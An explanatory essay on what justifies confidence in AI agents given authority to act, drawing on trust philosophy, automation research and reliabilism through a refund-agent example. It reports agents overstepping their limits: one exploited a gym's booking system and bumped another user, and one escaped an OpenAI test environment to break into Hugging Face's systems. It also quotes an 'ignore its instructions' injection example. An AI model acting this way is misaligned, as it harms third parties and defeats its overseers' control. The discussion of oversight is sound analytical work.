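# What justifies confidence in an AI system that is given authority to act

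## What is decided when an AI system is given authority to act?

An AI system has authority to act when the people responsible for it let it change something in the world, for example by sending a payment, booking a flight, editing a file or canceling an order. For a long time most people used AI for predictions and advice, and a person decided what to do with the result. Companies and private users now hand over whole tasks, and the system often completes most of the steps before anyone looks. They have some confidence that the work will go well. Philosophers of trust, statisticians, safety engineers and psychologists who study automation have worked on what such confidence consists of, how to measure it and what would justify it.

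### From advice to action

Most AI systems that are given authority to act run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of writing. On its own, the model produces only text. It becomes part of an *AI agent* when developers connect it to tools or accounts, so that some of what it writes is carried out as commands, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent solely by the tools that let it act. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also requires the model to control the course of the work, choosing tools as it goes and recognising when the job is finished, which excludes simple chatbots.

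When a user gives an AI system authority to act, the final decision passes from the user to the system. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses "consultation" for cases where a person asks an AI system for ideas but keeps the final choice, and "delegation" for cases where the person transfers the decision itself. A bad suggestion does harm only if someone follows it, but once a system acts, "failures become actions rather than advice" (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Separating Capability from Permission*).

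Someone who delegates a task also gives up some of the choice of how to do it, sometimes without noticing. In August 2026 The Indian Express reported on an Australian man who had asked his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, booked places weeks before bookings opened and removed a person ahead of him from the list. The man had not authorised it to use any means necessary.

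Such delegation is no longer unusual. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that more than 10 million people started using Muse, Meta's personal agent, within about two months of its release in September 2026, and that those who shop with it spend an average of $200 per purchase.

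### Authority and autonomy

*Authority* is what an organisation or user permits a system to do, such as issue refunds up to $50. *Autonomy* is how far the system may use that authority without a person approving each action. The two can vary separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised, so it has little authority and a great deal of autonomy. Another agent may have many tools but still ask its user for feedback before continuing.

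Feng and colleagues also argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is. They sketch five versions of one research assistant, all with the same model, tools, computer and user request. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries, while in the most autonomous, the user only observes.

An agent's ability to do a task also doesn't settle whether it is allowed to do it. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, rate each agent on two scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows. The capability rating sets the highest level of permission the agent can be given. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and they may choose a much lower level. If the risk is too high even with a person fully in control, the developers have to redesign the application. Companies already treat their staff this way, since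 an employee who is able to do a task alone may still need a manager's approval.

Whoever sets the approval rules does not control whether an action can be reversed. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a feature of the action itself, which depends on what the tool does and how difficult or expensive a rollback would be in practice. Requiring approval before a deletion may make deletions rarer, but it does not make them easier to undo.

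*Delegation* means handing a task to another party together with the authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes responsibility and accountability in what the delegator transfers. An argument in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a reason to leave out accountability when the receiving party is an AI system. An employee who misuses authority may lose a job or a professional reputation, and knows this while deciding what to do. An AI agent has no career to lose. Engineers can adjust it, take away its tools or shut it down, but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences of its mistakes.

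The obvious reply is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and that the law can pursue the company. DeBardeleben accepts much of this, but only if the company's liability takes the form of limits and records before the agent acts, since otherwise it takes effect only after the damage. On either view, granting authority leaves a person or an organisation answerable for what follows.

### One refund agent, four grants

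An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, compares the case with the refund policy and works out how much, if anything, the shop owes. OpenAI's guide describes refund approval as a suitable job for an agent because it calls for judgement and involves exceptions. The shop could give its agent any of four grants of authority.

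| Grant | What the agent may do | What a person does | What a mistake becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Write a proposed refund | Checks, corrects and sends it | A poor draft on a clerk's screen |
| Send after approval | Send a refund once a person agrees | Approves or rejects it | A wrong payment, if the approver misses it |
| Send alone up to $50 | Send small refunds by itself | Handles the larger ones | A wrong payment of up to $50 |
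| Delete records as well | Send small refunds alone and delete customer records | Handles the larger refunds | A wrong payment, or a lost record that the shop may never recover |

The model is the same in every row, and its skill at reading a complaint does not change when a manager changes a setting. Suppose it misjudges two requests in every hundred. Whether we can rely on it still depends on the setting.

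When the agent has authority only to write drafts, the shop relies on it to save typing and on the clerk to get the refund right. Two poor drafts in a hundred may then be well worth accepting for the typing saved.

When the agent needs approval to send refunds, the result depends heavily on the approver's attention. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, observes that a person can approve an output without understanding any of it, so approval by itself shows little. A quick approval can still be well considered if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them. In the shop, a note from the agent that reads "parcel lost, refund due" gives the clerk nothing to check. If the note links to the courier's tracking entry, the clerk can open the entry and see that the parcel arrived on Tuesday. How many of the two mistakes reach customers will depend on which kind of note the clerk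 gets and how long the clerk has to read it.

With permission to send up to $50 on its own, the agent lets both mistakes through. The shop now needs to know whether it can bear losses of that size and whether the error rate will stay at two in a hundred. *Reliability* is how consistently a system does what its owners intend under stated *operating conditions*, which are the kinds of cases, inputs and surroundings that the reliability claim covers. The surroundings include customers, who may behave differently when they learn that nobody checks small claims. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that orders the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. A dollar limit would stop that payment but not a run of false claims for $49.

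The figure of two in a hundred is almost no help in judging whether to give the system authority to delete customer records, because it counts mistakes about refunds, and deciding when to delete a record is a different task. The stakes are also different. Tomašev and colleagues class deleting a database as an irreversible task that needs stricter safeguards than, say, drafting an email. A shop that keeps good backups might be able to reverse a deletion, which would make this authority much less alarming, again with no change to the model.

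DeBardeleben's rule for such cases is that the more a system can change, and the harder those changes are to undo, the stronger the justification for trusting it must be. Trusting an assistant that only reads and summarises logs requires far less justification than trusting an agent with the credentials to alter a scientific simulation and submit the job.

Commercial products already leave this choice to their users. The Conversation's *Meta wants AI agents to handle your daily tasks* describes a setting in Muse for how often the agent must ask permission, so two people can give the same product quite different authority. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default for approval of each action. Anthropic found that newer users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users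 also interrupt the agent more often while it works, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so at least some of them have moved from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent work.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

When the shop lets the agent send a refund, it relies on the agent, whether or not the managers trust it. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people use automatic equipment, defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent (human or machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a refund clerk may have little trust in the agent's drafts but send them anyway because the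 queue is long.

*Trustworthiness* is the set of qualities in the other party that would make trust correct. A person can trust someone who lacks them or distrust someone who has them. Philosophers usually add that trust is more than reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray anyone. It is open to doubt whether trust in that fuller sense can apply to an AI agent. The thinner sense, a willingness to rely on another party despite the risk of being let down, is enough to describe the shop.

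Even in the thin sense of trust, according to the same entry, the more someone monitors and constrains another party past a certain point, the less they trust it. A shop that lets its agent only write drafts hardly trusts it and has little need to.

*Confidence* is a person's or organisation's degree of belief that a system will act correctly within the authority it has. It can be high when the system has little authority. The shop's manager, for example, may be nearly certain that the agent will handle drafts well but have no idea how it would handle deletions.

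### Granting too much and granting too little

Letting a system do more than the evidence supports is *over-reliance*, and letting it do less is *under-reliance*. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley use *misuse* for over-reliance on automatic equipment and *disuse* for neglecting equipment that would have helped. Lee and See use both terms and also name the attitudes behind them. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is *overtrust*, trust that falls short is *distrust*, and the match between trust and what the system can do is *calibration*.

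In one of their examples of misuse, pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. In another, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People were able to intervene in both cases. A refund shop would lose money rather than lives, but it could fail in much the same way if the clerk at the approval screen stopped paying attention.

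People can also rely too much on the barriers around a system. DeBardeleben describes a July 2026 incident during an internal OpenAI test of an agent's hacking ability. The agent was formally authorized to act only within the test, but it escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw. While looking for solutions to the test, it broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced attacks and had weakened its tendency to refuse them, relying on the containment to hold.

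Disuse leaves less evidence. Lee and See describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. In the shop, clerks would spend their days retyping refunds that the agent had got right, and customers would wait longer for their money. The shop would also learn less, because drafts show how often clerks correct the agent but not how customers behave when no clerk reviews the refunds.

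Anthropic reports signs of large-scale under-reliance, or what it calls a "deployment overhang", in which users give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. It compares an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with its own usage records. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a human would need, not how long the model runs. The success rate is a larger problem, because an agent that fails half the time on a long task should not be trusted to do it unchecked. The comparison is therefore better evidence that agents have unused ability than that users are wrong to withhold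 authority.

Some of that caution may require little sacrifice anyway. Anthropic estimated, from nearly a million tool calls by agents, that 73% had a person involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. Software work makes up almost half of the sample, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. If a shop let agents work on its customer database the way programmers let them work on code, mistakes would last longer.

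A shop can trust the same agent too little and too much at once, by having clerks recheck every $5 refund while the agent deletes records unwatched. So it does not help much to ask whether the shop's confidence in the agent is too high or too low overall. It is also unclear what kind of thing that confidence is. It may be a feeling, like that of a manager who lets the agent send money and does not worry about it. It may be a property of the system that stays the same from job to job, like a bridge's load limit. Or it may be a relation between how the agent behaves and what the shop allows it to do, in which case the same agent could deserve confidence with small refunds and none with customer records.

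## Is confidence in an AI system a feeling, a property of the system, or a relation?

The answer affects what an organisation should examine before it gives an AI agent more authority. If confidence is a feeling, the refund shop needs to ask its managers and clerks how they feel about the agent. If it is a property of the agent, a laboratory could measure it once and publish the result for every shop. If it is a relation between one shop, one agent and certain actions, the shop needs more than a survey or a certificate. The case for a relation is the strongest, but it includes something of the other two views, because confidence is a belief someone holds about how the system behaves.

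### Confidence as a feeling

An agent that would handle every refund correctly could still go unused because the manager lacked confidence in it, so it is natural to look for confidence in the manager. Lee and See did this in their 2004 review, which defines trust as an attitude. Other researchers had defined it as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable or even the state of being vulnerable. To sort out these definitions, Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. If trust were the behaviour itself, a manager who could not switch the agent on because the payment system was down would count as having lost trust in it.

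Trust guides people when a system is too complex to understand completely and the situation too changeable for fixed procedures. Lee and See group the sources of trust as performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The shop's manager might have seen three months of correct refunds, know that the agent checks each claim against the courier's records, and know that its developers built it for shops, not insurers. According to the research Lee and See review, trust based on several of these sources is steadier than trust based on one.

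Lee and See judge how well trust fits a system by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and capability. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the manager's trust barely rises, the resolution is poor. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or time. A manager with high functional specificity trusts the agent with lost parcels but doubts it on worn jackets. A manager with high temporal specificity becomes more careful in the week after the refund policy changes.

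All of these standards compare the attitude with what the system can do. The manager cannot learn what the system can do by examining the attitude, because two managers could feel equally at ease when only one of them has a good agent. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates actual from perceived trustworthiness for this reason. Engineers can make a system safe and reliable, but they cannot program trust, because people infer a system's trustworthiness from whatever cues they notice, including irrelevant ones. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) cites a medical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy.

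### Confidence as a property of the system

A bridge's load limit doesn't depend on what drivers think of the bridge. Much public policy on AI similarly treats trustworthiness as a set of qualities that a system has. The European Commission's guidelines, which Jacovi and colleagues tabulate, list seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Developers can build to such a list, auditors can check systems against it, and a shop could use it to compare two suppliers without asking how anyone feels about them.

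Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, object that people who list criteria for trustworthy AI have not explained why meeting them makes a system worthy of trust. A criterion can help us detect something without telling us what it is, as a high temperature is a sign of infection but does not tell us what an infection is. They think a system could conceivably lack transparency, accountability or fairness and still be trustworthy.

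Some philosophers would base confidence in a system on reliability alone. They reason that a person who depends on a system needs to know when its output is right, and that a conscience, even if engineers could build one, would not provide this knowledge. A clerk reviewing a draft refund learns little from knowing that the agent means well and much more from knowing that one in five such drafts is wrong. On this view, developers should make a system reliable and tell users how reliable it is, but they need not also call it trustworthy. This proposal avoids much confusion, and a shop can measure reliability.

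A single accuracy figure can mislead, though. Jacovi and colleagues imagine two models that are each right half the time on a yes-or-no task. One guesses at random. The other is more accurate on some kinds of cases than on others, and an explanation of its behaviour shows the user which. Only the second model gives its user a reason to accept some answers and ignore the rest.

The same thing happens with less extreme figures. Suppose Agent A and Agent B each judge 50 lost-parcel claims and 50 damage claims, and each gets 90 right. Agent A makes five mistakes on each kind of claim, while all ten of Agent B's mistakes are on damage claims. If that pattern holds up, the shop can let Agent B settle lost-parcel claims on its own, but it couldn't learn this from a certificate that gives both agents 90%.

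The certificate could list a separate figure for each kind of claim. That would be an improvement, and it would also move the account some way towards treating confidence as a relation, because each figure would give the system's reliability for that kind of claim. Similarly, a ten-tonne load limit is a property of a bridge, but whether a driver should cross depends on the weight of the lorry.

### The same patch, reviewed and unreviewed

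*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent writing a patch, a small change to a program's code, that fixes a failing test. In one arrangement, a developer reads the patch before accepting it and can catch it if it is incorrect or doesn't fit the surrounding code. In the other, the agent commits the identical patch to the program and nobody reads it. Correctness still matters, but a subtle mistake may now go unnoticed until the program fails in use, so the most important questions become how much damage a failure would do and how easily someone could find and repair it. The agent's consistency also matters more, because it will make the next such decision unsupervised too.

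The evidence needed to justify confidence in an AI agent depends on how its work is supervised. When a developer guides and checks the work, it may be enough to see that the result follows the developer's instructions. When nobody does, Pranav V and colleagues would ask for a log of what the agent did without review and a way to undo any change it made. Their framework is conceptual and not based on experiments, but this example does not depend on experimental evidence.

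The two arrangements differ in how people depend on the agent and its patch. The agent and patch are the same in both, and the developer might feel equally comfortable either way, so neither the feeling alone nor the properties of the agent and patch explain the difference.

For a single patch, confidence can be treated as a property of the system. If a patch is 98% likely to be right, it is just as likely to be right whether or not anyone reads it, and the developer only needs more confidence before committing it unread. But letting an agent commit its own work is a decision about months of patches, some of which it will write after the code around them has changed, and about whether anyone will find the bad ones in time. A developer who is 98% sure of one patch may have no idea about that, and needs different evidence to judge it. Whether we count the stakes as part of confidence or as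 part of the decision to act, the 98% is not much use until somebody specifies what the agent may do.

People may rely on an agent's work without having approved it. Pranav V and colleagues describe a developer who approves a program's design, written by one agent, and never rereads it after a different agent has written code from it. An assumption may have been harmless while the design was under discussion, but everything built on the design now depends on it. The developer still relies on the design agent through the coding agent's work. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson raised a similar worry about compilers, which turn a programmer's code into a program a computer can run. Anyone who runs the program also relies on every tool used to produce it.

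### Contracts, discretion and checking

Several accounts treat trust as a relation. Jacovi and colleagues define it with respect to a *contract*, a stated or implied expectation about what an AI model will do. A person trusts the model with respect to a contract if they perceive it as able to maintain the contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The model is trustworthy with respect to the contract if it really is able to maintain it. Trust does not arise if the person sees no risk.

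The contract can concern accuracy, privacy, equal treatment or anything else someone finds useful. It also includes the context, since a model that classifies medical samples well may do badly on samples unlike those it was trained on. Jacovi and colleagues treat each European requirement as a possible contract. This partly answers the complaint from Purves and colleagues, because a quality on the list now matters when somebody depends on it.

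The shop might tell its agent to pay only what the refund policy allows, never to pay more than $50, and to send all other cases to a clerk. The manager could be almost certain that the agent will respect the $50 limit, because the payment software enforces it, but much less certain that it will apply the policy correctly.

On the contract account, trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, researchers would measure how much people trust a system, make it better or worse at keeping its contract, and measure their trust again. If people trusted the system because of its attractive interface, their trust would not change. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that passing this test does not make the level of trust right, because trust could rise and fall with a system's performance and still be too high throughout.

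A contract works best when people can write down beforehand what counts as keeping it, and often they cannot. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, starts instead from *discretion*, the authority to settle a question that no rule settles in advance. A doctor used to rely on a small amount of data and her own observations to decide whether a fragile patient should receive a certain treatment. She now relies largely on a colour-coded risk score that the hospital's software calculates from the patient's records, so she has handed some of her discretion to the software. Nickel counts this as trust if she does it because she expects the software to perform well and because performing well is what the software is for, but not if she does it only because she has no other good option.

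Nickel describes discretion as a three-place relation, in which one party gives discretion to another within a domain. To judge whether the doctor's trust is sound, Nickel asks which question she is handing over, whether there are good reasons to do so, whether she has access to those reasons, and whether the authority has proper limits. Even if the score is accurate, her trust could still fail on access and limits. For example, the hospital's management might use the same software to compare doctors' performance without telling them.

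The refund agent needs a contract and some discretion. The policy settles whether the shop owes money for a parcel that never arrived, but probably not whether a worn elbow on a three-month-old jacket is a defect. The shop cannot list the right answers to such questions in advance, but it can say which questions the agent may answer, how much the agent may spend and when it must ask a clerk.

Ferrario and Loi define trust by its tension with monitoring, as "anti-monitoring", or reliance with little or no checking. They distinguish *simple trust*, a disposition to rely without checking and without any belief about trustworthiness, from *reflective trust*, which is only the belief that the trustee is trustworthy. *Paradigmatic trust* combines the two. In the ideal case, the belief is well founded and is the reason for not checking.

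They illustrate the account with doctors who use a diagnostic system. One has used it many times, knows its patterns of error and no longer checks it much, which is a paradigm case of trust. A more careful colleague also thinks well of the system but checks it anyway. A third doctor stops checking because the interface is easy to use or because other doctors praised it. A newcomer to the system checks everything, and the newcomer's evidence may support only very low trust.

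Ferrario's *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a quantity that every case of reliance has. Trust is higher when a person checks less or is more confident of the result. In one example, a lung specialist named Bob uses an AI system to read X-rays. He accepts its correct readings and rejects its wrong ones, as his colleagues do, but he also keeps going back to the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and asks an engineer to build him a special interface. His results are as good as his colleagues' but take much more effort, and Ferrario counts that difference as a difference in trust.

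Checking is easier to observe than an attitude, so the account should appeal to anyone who wants to measure trust, but checking is a poorer guide to confidence. Ferrario notes that Bob's hospital requires certain checks, so his confidence can grow while his checking stays the same. The clerk who sends drafts along because the queue is long checks little despite having little confidence.

Ferrario and Loi also observe that when a doctor critically examines an AI system's output, patients depend on the doctor and the system together, and the pair may be more reliable than the system alone. Patients then have reason to trust the pair because the doctor does not trust the system completely. Likewise, users of the reviewed patch depend on an agent and a developer, while users of the unreviewed patch depend only on an agent. So if the word "system" covers the reviewer, a property of the system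 did change between the two arrangements.

### The five parts of the relation

Philosophers often analyse trust as a relation between the one who trusts, the one they trust and the action they expect, as *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) notes. Lee and See take a similar view, saying that trust depends on both parties and on the goals involved. For an AI agent with authority to act, a full statement of confidence also needs the conditions and the evidence, so it has the form *this person or organisation is confident in this system, for these actions, under these conditions, on this evidence*. The other parts specify what the confidence is about, while the evidence is its basis, and someone can be very confident without any evidence.

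| | A patch that a developer reads | Patches that an agent commits alone | Refunds up to $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relies | People who use the program | People who use the program | The shop |
| On which system | The agent and the developer | The agent | The current version of the agent, with its payment tool |
| For which actions | One change | A long series of changes | Deciding and paying small claims |
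| Under which conditions | The developer has time to read the code properly | The agent works on the same program and the same kinds of task | The present refund policy and the usual mix of customers |
| On what evidence | A passing test and the developer's reading | A log of earlier unreviewed changes, repeated runs of the same tasks and a working way to undo changes | A check of past payments, including some from after customers learned that no clerk reviews them |

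How much confidence is reasonable can depend on who has it, which system it is in, and the conditions the system works under. A refund agent that refuses every doubtful claim might deserve the shop's confidence, since it pays out very little by mistake, but not the confidence of a customer with a genuine claim and no receipt. If the supplier replaces the model, the product may keep its name while some of the old evidence no longer applies. An agent with an excellent record in March may face quite different claims after Christmas.

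When the evidence comes from published research, it is easy to overlook which actions it covers. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most studies of trust in AI have examined systems that inform or recommend. Someone who used such a study as evidence about an agent that sends money would be applying it to a kind of action it did not examine.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers say that we can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. Ryan argued in 2020, as Nickel summarises, that genuine trust involves expecting the other party to live up to a commitment, or crediting it with goodwill, and that an AI system has neither goodwill nor the moral agency that a commitment requires. Ryan also thinks that trusting AI does harm, because it gives the machine a responsibility that belongs to the people who developed and installed it. Hatherley, who also holds that AI can be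 reliable but not trustworthy, worries that very reliable systems will displace doctors' authority and put patients' trust in their doctors at risk.

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that this assumes trust describes only relations between humans. Ferrario adds that philosophers have not agreed on what trust between humans is. A small child trusts a parent without rationally assessing the parent's abilities, which is a problem for accounts that base trust on reasoned belief. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, which is a problem for accounts that base trust on goodwill. If the theories disagree about trust between people, it is hard to use any one of them to rule out trust in machines.

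Nickel offers a way to trust a machine and keep the responsibility with people. Someone who orders many parcels may come to trust whoever delivers them without seeing the person. The doctor who uses the risk score might similarly trust, through the software, the people who designed and installed it. By inviting her to give up some of her own judgement, they take on an obligation to her. Nickel admits a difficulty with this account, since the doctor accepts the software's output and not any engineer's word, and good engineers can build a bad product.

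Purves and colleagues see a dilemma. Some accounts reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents, which makes "trustworthy AI" nonsense, while others reduce it to reliability, so the term adds nothing. They try to avoid both problems by treating an AI system as part of an institution. On their account, the system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation and gives public evidence that it does so. They apply this only to systems that inform decisions about whether someone qualifies for good or bad treatment, and deciding on a refund seems to be such a decision.

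People do talk as if they could trust AI. According to a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants thought it made sense to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Ryan could accept this finding about how people use the word and reply that they are making a mistake.

The shop's confidence is a belief about what the agent will do, and people can have that kind of belief about a bridge. Ryan may well be right about the fullest sense of trust, but the shop does not have to settle that question, and every entry in the table makes sense without the word "trust". Ryan's warning about responsibility still applies, since the shop has to answer for a wrong payment.

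### Does a relation make confidence a matter of opinion?

Even if confidence depends partly on who has it, a person can still have too much or too little. The safe dose of a medicine also depends on who takes it, but a parent cannot make an adult dose safe for a child by feeling sure about it. Once the shop has said what the agent may do and under which conditions, whether the agent does it properly is a matter of fact. Pranav V and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their framework concerns whether a given arrangement deserves trust, and they set aside people's perceptions, which vary with experience, organisational culture and interface design.

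Still, two managers who have seen different evidence should probably not be equally confident in the same agent. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) points out that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust an AI system even when it formally complies with ethical principles. In terms of the five parts, they have evidence about the institutions that run such systems, and that evidence remains relevant even if the system is certified as compliant.

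The contract also involves a choice of values. Jacovi and colleagues point out that researchers measure fairness in several ways, and that no system can satisfy them all. One measure, demographic parity, requires a system to give favourable decisions to different groups at the same rate. Another requires equal error rates. Suppose a careless courier breaks far more parcels in one region than elsewhere. An agent that approves damage claims at the same rate everywhere will have to refuse genuine claims in that region or pay false ones in the others. Testing can show whether the agent provides the kind of fairness the shop has chosen, but not which kind the shop owes its customers.

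A good result does not prove that the confidence behind it was justified. A manager may buy an agent because of a slick demonstration, and the agent may turn out to be excellent. Jacovi and colleagues would still call the manager's trust unwarranted, because the same demonstration would have persuaded the manager to buy a bad agent just as easily.

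## What makes confidence justified and not merely lucky?

Suppose two shops use the same refund agent, which gets 98% of refunds right. Ruth, who manages one shop, watched the supplier demonstrate the agent on ten requests. It settled all ten correctly, and she came away 98% confident that it would get any given refund right. Colin, who manages the other shop, had an auditor draw 500 past requests at random and compare the agent's decisions with what the shop owed. The agent got 490 right, so Colin is also 98% confident. Both managers' confidence matches the agent's true success rate, but Ruth's matches it by luck, because the supplier chose the ten requests she saw.

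Philosophers have long tried to say what separates a belief like Colin's from one like Ruth's. Several writers on AI have taken up an answer called *reliabilism*, according to which the difference lies in how each person came to hold the belief.

### How the belief came about

Earlier philosophers had looked for justification in features of a belief other than its cause, such as whether the person could doubt it or whether it could be false. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, objects with the case of Nelson, who believes a complicated mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. Mathematical truths are necessary, so Nelson's belief can't be false, but it is unjustified because of the reasoning that caused it.

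Goldman then observes that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to the truth. He proposes that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. On this view, called *process reliabilism*, justification comes in degrees, so someone who sees an animal from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpses it from far away.

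Goldman gives no exact figure for how reliable a process must be, but he doesn't require perfection, so a justified belief can be false. Ruth was right without being justified, and Colin would have been justified but wrong if his 500 requests had happened to be unusually easy.

Goldman also allows that people can be justified without being able to say why, for example when they have forgotten their original evidence. Colin could lose the auditor's report, forget what was in it, and still be justified. That may be good enough for a private belief, but a shop that has to answer for wrong payments will want to keep the report.

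Even if both managers are right, it matters how they got there, because a reliable method makes them more likely to be right next time. Goldman, quoted in *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), compares this to making espresso. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. When the supplier releases a new version of the agent, Ruth will watch another demonstration and Colin will order another audit, but only Colin can expect to be right again.

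### Reliabilism for computers

Colin's belief about the agent's success rate comes from an audit, but his belief that a particular customer is owed $30 comes from the agent itself. No one can follow every step the agent took to reach that conclusion. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to people who don't know all the steps that matter to its result. Durán and Formanek, writing about computer simulations in science, argue that people can be justified in believing the result of such a process if the simulation is reliable, a view they call *computational reliabilism*. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies this view to AI more cautiously. It argues that reliability gives people reasons to use a system's outputs when they decide and act, but that further evidence can defeat those reasons.

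Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, none of which requires anyone to follow all its steps:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the model behind it, and validation checks that the model fits the world. In the shop, an engineer might verify that the payment tool sends the exact amount the agent decided on. Colin's audit was a form of validation.
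- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether differently built models give the same result. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people and the other whole populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though not on how many people it would affect. A shop could give the same requests to agents built on different language models, but models that learned from much the same text may share mistakes.
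- **A history of success and failure.** Methods of building simulations bring a record with them from earlier projects. The record may not carry over if someone uses the method in a very different field.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose many of a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible. An experienced clerk might notice that the agent approves twice as many jacket claims as any colleague would.

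Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation much stronger grounds for confidence than expert opinion, which can be idiosyncratic, but they offer no way to measure the difference. In climate science, where data for validation are scarce, they accept that expert knowledge has to count for more.

Durán and Formanek also depart from Goldman by asking people to give reasons to think their methods of checking are reliable. A simulation that depends on random numbers, for example, deserves no confidence if its random number generator is faulty. So Colin should have some reason to think his auditor is competent, and perhaps a reason to believe whoever told him so. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

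### Two problems with a high success rate

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored about 95% on a standard measure of accuracy. When they retrained it with the labels assigned at random, the score fell to 48%, so the network had evidently found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal because of their face. Developers can produce high accuracy by choosing the data and settings carefully, and a program can match its labels without giving anyone a reason to believe that the labels are true.

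A refund audit can go wrong in the same way. If the auditor treats the clerks' old decisions as the right answers, and the clerks wrongly refused most claims from one district, an agent that copies those decisions will score very well. Goldman's theory can account for this. He requires only that reasoning usually lead to true beliefs when it starts from true ones, but he also requires that the starting beliefs be justified.

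The face classifier is still awkward for reliabilists, because a 95% success rate looks like reliability. Durán replies that a score is only one indicator among many, and that reliability also depends on scientific practice and on scrutiny by other researchers. The reply is reasonable, but it relies mostly on what we already know about faces and crime, not on the success rate.

Humphreys raises a different problem, that a rare error can be serious enough to destroy our grounds for relying on a program while barely changing its success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included parts from the earlier Ariane 4, where they had worked properly. Ariane 5 flew faster, and a velocity figure became too large for the format the software used to store it. Similarly,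 a refund agent that handles 10,000 requests and once sends $40,000 instead of $40 still has a success rate of 99.99%.

Durán responds that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. A formal mathematical check would have caught the Ariane fault, so engineers had less reason to rely on the software than its record suggested. This explains past failures well but helps less beforehand, when nobody knows which indicator is missing.

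### When is a degree of confidence justified?

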